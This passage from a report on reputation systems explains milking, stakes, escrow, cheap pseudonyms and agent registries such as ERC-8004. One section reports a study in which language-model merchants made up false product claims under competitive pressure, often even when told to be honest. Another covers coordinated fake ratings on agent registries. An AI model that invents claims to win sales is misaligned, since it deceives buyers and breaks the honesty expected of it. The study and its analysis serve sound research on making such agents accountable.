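An attacker that knew the length of the memory would match its cycle to it. Srivatsa and colleagues tried three less regular patterns, including random switching and gradual decline, and these took the attacker 1.4 to 2.3 times as much effort. To store a long memory in little space, they average older periods in longer and longer blocks, so eight numbers cover about 256 periods.

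However, the cost does not measure profit. An attacker might do a lot of good work on tiny deals, gain little trust and still profit by cheating on a large deal. The simulations did not vary the size of deals, so they do not show whether TrustGuard makes this strategy unprofitable.

### Counting deals by their value

Weighting each rating by the value of the deal makes it harder to offset a large betrayal with small honest sales. After cheating on the $2,000 order, the seller of printer parts still scores 99 per cent if every deal counts equally, but only 33 per cent with weighting. The next buyer would stay away, but weighting would not have protected the firm that placed the $2,000 order, because the seller's score was perfect under both rules before that deal.

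To protect the first victim as well, a platform has to limit the size of the deals a seller can accept. Basic Trunits, one of the five systems that Kerr and Cohen tested, does this by requiring a seller to have enough units of trust to cover the value of each sale. The platform locks those units until the buyer reports on the sale. The seller then gains more units if the sale was honest and loses the locked ones if it was not. Sellers that were honest on small deals and cheated on large ones earned 35 per cent as much as honest sellers under this system. They earned more than honest sellers under each of the other four.

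However, a seller with a steady business keeps earning units it does not need, and it can cheat with the surplus without losing any honest trade. Kerr and Cohen call this "surplus trust". New sellers also need some units to begin with, which rewards sellers for resetting their identities. In the simulations, sellers that never delivered anything and kept opening new accounts earned nearly three times as much as honest ones.

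A limit based on past sales alone can also be too generous. In the earlier trust game, a seller with a discount factor of β = 0.9 gains by cheating on any order more than 18 times the size of its later orders. A limit below 18 times the seller's usual order would therefore keep it honest if its business stays at the same level, but a seller whose trade is about to shrink would need a lower limit.

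### Letting the stakes rise slowly

Partners can limit the damage from betrayal by starting with small deals and increasing them over time. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who set the stakes together while each is unsure whether the other will betray. In a later version, *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), a principal chooses the size of each project. An agent then either works honestly or betrays the principal, and betrayal ends the relationship.

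Suppose honest work on a full-size project pays each side 1 a round, betrayal pays the agent x once, and all payoffs shrink in proportion for smaller projects. With β = 0.9, a lifetime of honest full-size work is worth 10, so an agent with x above 10 will betray sooner or later. If it betrays now, it gets x times the current stakes. If it waits one round, it gets paid for honest work and can then betray at higher stakes. It betrays now if the stakes grow each round by a factor of less than

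(1 − 1/x)/β.

| Agent's payoff from betraying on a full-size project | Growth in stakes per round above which it waits |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 10% |

Slow growth in the stakes therefore leads the agents with the most to gain from betrayal to act early, when they can do little harm. Fast growth encourages them to behave well until the stakes are highest and then betray, which is reputation milking. In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation is possible however common the bad types are. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* describes equilibria in which good and bad types separate quickly.

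Raising the stakes slowly reduces what honest partners earn. If the stakes start at a fifth of full size and grow by 5 per cent a round, they take 33 rounds to reach full size. With β = 0.9, two honest partners earn about a third of what they would earn if they started at full size.

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, measured this trade-off in the laboratory. They compared two versions of a trust game under four sets of conditions. In one version, people could choose between three levels of trust or refuse to deal, while in the other they could only trust fully or refuse. The extra levels raised joint earnings only when some partners were programs that always cheated and the returns to trust were fairly low. Under the other conditions, most people were willing to trust fully from the start, and the option of starting small either made no difference or reduced joint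 earnings.

*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), an experiment with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, supports a similar balance. It found that players can encourage cooperation by making the stakes larger in the second round than in the first, but not too much larger.

A betrayal ends the relationship in Hua and Watson's model. In a marketplace, the agent could find another partner, so the limit on its deals has to carry over from one partner to the next. If the agent can open a new account, it can escape that limit, but it has to start again with small deals and work back up to larger ones.

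### Harsher penalties for the highly rated

A milker cheats when people trust it most, so a platform might punish highly rated agents more severely. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule, called CARP, for marketplaces where language models write the product listings. The platform cannot check whether a listing is true, so it relies on complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake.

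Let r be a merchant's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D the share of its buyers who complain. CARP sets

penalty = c × (1 + k × r) × max(0, D − τ).

The platform chooses the general severity c. The tolerance τ is a rate of complaints that brings no penalty, and k determines how much the penalty grows with reputation. After each round,

new reputation = r + ρ × (1 − r) − penalty,

where ρ is a fixed rate of recovery, and the platform keeps the result between 0 and 1.

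The tolerance protects honest merchants. In the simulated market, about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and Yang and colleagues set τ at 7.5 per cent. A platform that does not know its rate of false complaints can estimate it from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group.

Yang and colleagues penalise trusted merchants more because they assume that buyers check these merchants' claims less carefully and so complain less often when misled. In their model, misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Setting k = 3.6 offsets this difference. If 17.5 per cent of buyers complain, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c, and one with a reputation of 0.2 loses about 0.17c. However, the 4.6 ratio is an assumption, because no one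 can tell from complaints alone how many misled buyers stayed silent. The extra penalty also compensates only for missing complaints, so it may have to rise further if trust brings much larger orders too.

### How merchants responded to CARP

Yang and colleagues used real product catalogues and four language models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each merchant saw only some of its product's true features, along with its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. Even when the models were told to list only genuine features, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false. Yang and colleagues describe this as inventing claims in most listings, although they measured the share of added claims rather than of listings.

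The pressure partly contradicted the instruction to be honest. One prompt made beating competitors the merchant's "ONLY objective", and another told it to "ignore generic disclaimers". Rates varied from 43 to 93 per cent across six wordings of the honesty instruction. A warning that false claims would damage the merchant's reputation helped most, but only with two of the models. With that warning, rates under pressure to win fell to 43 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at 72 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 81 per cent for Gemma-3-27B.

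With all four models, CARP gave the best combined results for consumers and honest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 89 per cent when Yang and colleagues removed its tolerance and 91 to 96 per cent under four other penalty rules, including a beta score and a recency-weighted score.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants that lied. To change their conduct, Yang and colleagues added SPARC, a note that appears in a merchant's prompt after its reputation falls. The note tells the merchant to reverse its latest change and does not mention honesty. In one version, a reminder of the lesson stays in the prompt for the rest of the run.

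With this lasting reminder, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, to 16 and 20 per cent. It fell by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models, which had fabricated less without it. A neutral note of similar length had almost no effect.

Without the reminder, merchants went back to inventing claims once their reputation recovered. This resembles milking, because their conduct changed with their reputation. But the reminder also disappeared when their reputation stopped falling, so they may have been responding to its absence. A company that wants its agent to maximize profit would have little reason to install SPARC, so a platform can rely on SPARC only if the platform controls the merchants' prompts.

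The tests do not include a merchant that plans to build a reputation and then exploit it. The only deliberately strategic merchant had instructions to lie as much as it could without exceeding the tolerated limit. It did not know the exact limit and lied far too much, with fabrication rates of 47 to 77 per cent, so its reputation collapsed. Yang and colleagues also calculated that a perfectly informed liar who stayed exactly at the limit would mislead about 2 per cent of buyers, or 12.5 per cent if false complaints were four times as common.

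They call this the worst case, but it covers only liars that never incur a penalty. A milker might lie profitably for a while, accept a large penalty, and then wait to recover, because CARP's formula restores part of a merchant's lost reputation every round. The main runs lasted only five or six rounds, which left little time for this cycle. CARP may still make milking unprofitable, but these results do not show it.

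### Testing a rule against cheaters that plan

Most tests use scripted cheaters, as Kerr and Cohen did. Their simulated market ran for 1,000 days with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random and a third followed the script being tested. The next table shows a cheater's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's over the second half of each run.

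| System | Cheats at random | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens a new account | Honest on small deals, cheats on large ones | Several scripts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta Reputation System | 63% | 59% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% | 578% |

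TRAVOS did best of the four ordinary scoring systems against random cheats and worst against sellers that cheated only on large deals. Buyers using TRAVOS rely on their own experience once they have enough of it, so they ignore other buyers' warnings when a familiar seller starts to cheat. Sellers that ran several scripts at once through separate accounts beat every system. They did not need to know which system the market used, because the accounts whose scripts worked attracted the most business.

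Kerr and Cohen point out that a successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one does not prove that a system is safe. Comparing two rules against the same scripted attack can also be misleading, because one rule may happen to handle that particular attack better.

Choo, Jiang and Yu (2014), in *COMPARS*, therefore let the attacker plan. Before each deal, it simulates how the next few deals would go if it cheated or behaved well, then picks the more profitable option. Cheating earns twice as much as honesty at any level of trust, and both earn more when trust is higher. Choo and colleagues count how many deals the attacker needs to reach a target profit, and a better rule makes that number higher.

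Choo and colleagues compared three systems in a simulated market of 100 users. When the attacker looked one deal ahead, EigenTrust withstood the attack much longer than PeerTrust and TNA-SL. When the attacker looked five deals ahead, EigenTrust was no better than TNA-SL. EigenTrust gives extra weight to ratings from a few users who are designated as trusted from the start, so an attacker that plans further ahead can serve those users well and cheat the others. Choo and colleagues caution that different assumptions about users and profits could change the ranking.

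How far ahead the attacker looks can determine whether a test finds any milking. In the earlier example, where buyers see a seller's last two acts, a three-round milking cycle earns 10, while three honest rounds earn 9.

| Rounds the seller considers, including the current one | What it does, starting with a clean record | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always cheats | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | never cheats | 3 |
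| 4 | cheats, rebuilds its record and cheats again | 3.33 |

A seller that considers only two or three rounds never cheats, because cheating a little later always looks better. It has to consider four rounds before it counts enough of the benefit of rebuilding its record to cheat. A tester who stopped at three rounds would conclude that a record of two acts keeps sellers honest, although milking is the most profitable strategy for a patient seller.

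## What deters a final betrayal that no later score can punish?

A score can deter betrayal only if the agent would lose future business. It therefore has no effect on an agent that is about to leave for good, and often little effect on one that can return under a new name. Other measures can still work, though all of them burden honest agents to some extent. These include a stake that the agent would lose, an identity it cannot replace, and an arrangement that leaves it little to take.

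### The most a score can take away

Suppose continuing under a good name is worth V to an agent, and starting again under a new name is worth N. An agent whose score falls can abandon it and start again, so the most it can lose is V − N, however harsh the scoring rule. If buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, V and N are equal and the agent loses nothing by betraying a buyer.

Buyers can lower N by making newcomers earn trust. In the earlier trust game, a seller earns 4 from an order of the usual size if it is honest and 6 if it cheats. Suppose β = 0.9 and a new seller has to trade without profit for its first few rounds. One such round is enough to deter cheating on an order of the usual size, but an order ten times as large requires eight. No number of rounds is enough for an order more than 18 times the usual size because, as calculated earlier, it would tempt even a seller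 that could never trade again.

For a seller that is leaving for good, V and N are both zero, so neither a waiting period nor a scoring rule affects its last deal.

### What eBay sellers do before they leave

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sales grew by 5 per cent per week until a seller's first negative rating, then shrank by 8 per cent per week. Sellers who stayed on the site therefore had a strong reason to protect their ratings.

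Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage. In an earlier working paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu explain the faster arrival with a model in which sellers put in less effort once a first negative rating has lowered their reputation.

Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average, which could be a sign of either deliberate cheating or a failing business. The higher exit rate among poorly rated sellers seems to point to failing businesses, since a milker would plan its exit while its rating was high, though a milker could also have a low rating by the time it left because its victims had reported it.

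A researcher would need the date of each bad deal as well as the date of its rating to tell the two explanations apart. A seller that cheated because it was leaving would have made the bad deals while its rating was still good.

The working paper's model predicts that sellers with bad records are more likely to leave, possibly to return under a new identity. It also predicts that good sellers will build up ratings by buying things on the site, which is a quick way to make a new account look established.

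### The cost of cheap identities

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) showed that free identity changes harm honest people even when nobody deliberately cheats and returns under a new name. In their model, players meet at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and newcomers replace a fixed share of players each round.

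If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round, and nobody gains by defecting. But a player who can change names for free can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Players could prevent this if they all stopped cooperating forever after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

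A more robust solution is to make newcomers *pay dues*. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects in return. An established player gains 1 by defecting against another, so starting again under a new name must reduce a player's payoff by at least 1 on average. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. The average payoff is then about 0.95 a round, compared with 1 if names were permanent.

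Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. In this model, distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can change names freely. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, a follow-up study by Feldman and Chuang, found that free name changes also make cooperation less stable. Dues are less wasteful than making newcomers start with small deals, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose.

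Dues deter only players who intend to come back. Players in the model do not know when they will leave, and Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that people who choose when to leave may defect before they go. They cite work by Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. But the buyer could then milk a reputation it had not earned.

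An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues, and players could then trust newcomers immediately. But people value money differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, so cooperation is worth about 10 to each of them. A fee of 1 is worth 1 in these units to a poor player but only 0.01 to a rich one. To deter rich players from defecting and returning under a new name, the fee would have to be more than 100, which no poor player would pay to gain 10. Sharing the fees among the players would offset some of the cost, but it would also encourage people to stay only to collect them.

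Friedman and Resnick propose a name that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then signs the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other players can verify the signature without learning who holds the name, and they refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks one. This restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor. For AI agents, the name would have to belong to the agent's owner, because one owner can run any number of agents.

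### Why a better reputation can make betrayal more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* models an agent that can either go on earning fees or betray its clients and start again. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a score and a *depth of record*, both between 0 and 1. Depth measures how much recent evidence supports the score.
2. These two numbers determine the agent's business v, the amount that clients entrust to it in each round. In the baseline, v is the square root of score × depth and has a maximum of 1. A perfect score with a depth of only 0.01 therefore attracts a tenth of the maximum.
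3. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business, and it pays for the effort that keeps its score up.
4. An agent that betrays its clients takes a share θ of the business, pays a re-entry cost R and starts again under a new identity with business v₀.
5. The platform may require a stake equal to a share S of the business. A betrayer loses the stake. An honest agent keeps it but pays a holding cost a in each round for every unit staked, because it cannot use that money elsewhere.

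More business increases the future fees that the agent would lose by betraying its clients, but also increases what it can take from them now. The balance is easiest to calculate when scores move so slowly that they hardly change. An honest agent then keeps the same business indefinitely, and its fees are worth fv/(1 − β). Without a stake, and if the agent would be honest after starting again, betrayal pays when

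θv − R + βfv₀/(1 − β) > fv/(1 − β).

The last term on the left is the value of the fees the agent would earn under its new identity. Each extra unit of business adds θ to the left side and f/(1 − β) to the right. The temptation to betray therefore rises with reputation if θ(1 − β) exceeds f, and falls if it is less than f.

In the baseline, θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, R = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01, so the tipping point is a discount factor of about 0.914. Each cell in the next table gives the value of betraying, then the value of staying honest. The holding cost in the last column is 0.02.

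| Business v | β = 0.90, no stake | β = 0.95, no stake | β = 0.90, stake of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.095, 0.120 | 0.101, 0.240 | 0.055, 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.305, 0.300 | 0.311, 0.600 | 0.205, 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.655, 0.600 | 0.661, 1.200 | 0.455, 0.560 |

With β = 0.90 and no stake, betrayal earns an agent more than honesty once its business passes about 0.45 of the maximum. Agents with less business stay honest because the re-entry cost would take too much of their gains from betrayal. With β = 0.95, betrayal never earns more than honesty. A stake of 0.2 deters betrayal at β = 0.90 because it cuts the betrayer's share from 0.7 to 0.5 but the honest agent's net fee only from 0.06 to 0.056.

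The temptation to betray can rise with reputation without ever becoming strong enough to act on. In the baseline, this happens when β is between about 0.909 and 0.914.

### When scores move faster

These figures are exact only in the limit of very slow score updates. In that limit, a betrayer never rebuilds its business, and an honest agent keeps its score without effort. Both assumptions overstate the value of honesty to an agent already at the top score. In the baseline, the effort needed to keep a perfect score costs 0.125 a round, while fees never exceed 0.06, so if scores moved, an agent with a perfect score would do better to let it fall.

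*Tempting the Agent* also solves the full model by computer. When the update weights for score and depth are both 0.001, the results almost match the simple formula. With those weights and β = 0.9, a large enough stake makes betrayal unprofitable in every case.

As the weights increase towards 0.2, the boundary between honesty and betrayal moves further from where the formula puts it, and temptation no longer always rises with reputation. Many of the recency-weighted scores discussed earlier had weights of 0.1 or more, so the formula can't reliably set limits for them. But in the full model, greater patience and larger stakes still generally narrow the range of reputations at which betrayal is worthwhile.

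The model also compares a betrayer that loses its old identity with one that keeps it. Suppose the update weight is 0.1 and a betrayal counts as the worst possible rating. An agent with a perfect score and a deep record falls only to 0.9 and keeps about 95 per cent of its business. It would keep 1 per cent if it had to start again under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* proves that, if the value of each reputation is held fixed, betrayal is at least as tempting when more of the record survives. The result generally still holds when the full model recalculates those values.

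A betrayer therefore gains by abandoning its identity only when that identity has become worth less than a new one. If a platform responds to serious cheating with just one bad rating on a long record, the betrayer will prefer to keep its old identity. The platform has to remove the standing that the old identity carries.

Reputation also affects how hard an agent works if it never betrays its clients. *Tempting the Agent* proves that a higher score never increases such an agent's effort, because each further improvement brings in less extra business. A deeper record never reduces effort, but a larger stake can, since it makes additional business less profitable. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents betrayal.

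### How large a stake has to be

A stake can also weaken the incentive to stay honest, because an honest agent pays the holding cost every round, while a betrayer loses the stake only once. With β = 0.975 and a holding cost of 0.05, a stake of 0.2 costs an agent with the maximum business 0.01 a round. That is worth 0.4 over all future rounds, while a betrayer loses only 0.2. In the baseline, the stake reduces the advantage of honesty over betrayal from about 1.73 to 1.53.

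This reversal can affect agents with enough business when the holding cost exceeds 1 − β. In the limit of slow updates, it never makes betrayal the better choice for an agent that would otherwise be honest, as long as the holding cost is below the fee. A holding cost that used up the whole fee might drive agents to betrayal, but *Tempting the Agent* leaves that case open. A platform can reduce the holding cost by paying interest on stakes or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

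A stake of about 0.07, less than the 0.2 in the table, would keep the agent with β = 0.90 honest at every level of business, because it also has future fees to lose. Neither stake would stop the same agent in its last round, when it would compare its gain from betrayal, θ − S, with its gain from one more honest round, f − aS. With a holding cost of 0.02, the stake S must be at least 0.65 to deter betrayal in that round. A stake that large costs an honest agent more than a fifth of its fees.

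The stake must be even larger if victims cannot always prove the betrayal. If the agent loses its stake only half the time, S must be at least 1.33, so the agent would have to deposit more than its clients entrust to it, which few honest agents could afford.

Limiting what an agent can take is often cheaper. If θ were 0.2 instead of 0.7 and proof were certain, a stake of about 0.14 would deter even an agent in its last round. A platform could lower θ by splitting a large order into several deliveries and releasing payment for each separately.

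### A public registry for AI agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the standard for public agent registries, does not include stakes of its own. It proposes three registries: one for agents' identities, one for their ratings and one for independent checks of their work. It leaves outside services to turn ratings into scores and other protocols to penalize bad work. In its discussion forum, one contributor argued that a single bond mechanism would suit too few of the ways people use AI agents.

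In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identities and ratings recorded on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found about 173,000 registered agents. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 per cent had a valid description that listed at least one service. The registry for independent checks was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains.

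A rating consists of a number and two free-form labels, with an optional link to evidence such as a proof of payment. Reviewers don't have to put up a stake or prove that they have dealt with the agent. The registry stops an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but the owner can rate it from another account. Unlike the current version, the original proposal required an agent to authorize a client's feedback when it accepted the job. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had no link to a payment or a task.

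Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged groups of reviewers with the same original source of funds.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings recorded | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
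| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The largest groups of reviewers with shared funding also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels, which suggests automation. Shared funding alone does not prove that reviewers were working together. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged reviewers typically raised the average score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

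Fake ratings make milking more attractive by shortening the time a betrayer needs to rebuild its reputation. In the baseline of *Tempting the Agent*, a new identity has a score and a depth of 0.01 each. If its owner could buy it a perfect score, its business would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.95, betrayal is never profitable without the bought score, but with it, betrayal would be profitable for any agent with less than about two-thirds of the maximum business. After the first betrayal, the agent would do best to cheat in every round, each time under a new name.

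That calculation assumes that clients keep trusting new names with bought scores. They would probably become suspicious, and honest newcomers would then suffer, as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verified payment or task, and that influencing a score cost more when more money depends on that score. For example, reviewers could deposit a stake that they lose if a dispute shows that their rating was false. These changes would make it more expensive to fake a new reputation, but would not stop an agent with a genuine record from cheating in its last deal.

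### What lasting identity, escrow and stakes require

For an identity to be lasting, penalties have to follow the agent's owner as well as the account. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, which proposes a way to link an agent's accounts on different blockchains, would do part of this. If an agent lost a stake on one blockchain, the penalty would stay on its main identity even after it removed the link to that blockchain, while good ratings would count only as long as the link was in place. But an owner could still escape the penalty by opening a second main identity, so the system would need to limit each owner to one.

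An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so an agent can also sell it. As in Tadelis's work, the chance to sell a good name gives a departing agent a reason to stay honest. However, the transfer is public, so clients can discount a record that the current owner did not earn. Discounting protects them from a buyer who plans to milk the name, but it also lowers the name's price and so weakens the seller's reason to stay honest.

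A permanent record will not deter an agent that is leaving for good unless the consequences reach its owner elsewhere. Courts can impose those consequences if someone can identify the owner, but the risk of prison did not stop Stewart Richardson, the figurine dealer.

In *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. This protects the buyer just as well when the seller is leaving the market. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of escrow for AI agents. The client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money. The client gets a refund if the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires. With escrow, the firm that ordered $2,000 worth of printer parts could have recovered its money after opening the box of scrap.

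Escrow requires a competent, honest evaluator, but an evaluator can milk its reputation too. It might give fair verdicts on small jobs for months and then take a bribe on a large one. In the *ERC-8183* discussion forum, one contributor describes evaluators that would deposit stakes and receive jobs partly at random, so that clients could not choose a friendly one. The contributor notes that the stake works only if an evaluator would lose more than it could gain from corruption.

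Escrow also protects only the money inside it. If an agent manages a client's savings, holding back its fee does little to stop it from taking the savings. Escrow doesn't help when a fault appears only after the evaluator has released the payment. Friedman and Resnick add that escrow services have significant transaction costs, which matter most for small deals.

A stake can cover losses that escrow misses, but someone has to establish that the agent cheated. This was easy in the market Lei and colleagues simulated, where the true quality of every product was known and a buyer's challenge always reached the right result. Disputes over legal advice or software would be harder to settle, and a mistaken verdict against an honest agent would take its stake.

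The stake also has to stay locked until clients have had time to discover a betrayal. If they need 14 days, as in Kerr and Cohen's marketplace, an agent that could withdraw its stake immediately after its last deal would lose nothing by cheating. Finally, the stake has to cover everything the agent could take at once. An agent that deposits $1,000 and accepts ten jobs worth $1,000 each has only $100 at risk for each job, so the platform must require a larger deposit as the agent takes on more work or limit the agent's open jobs.
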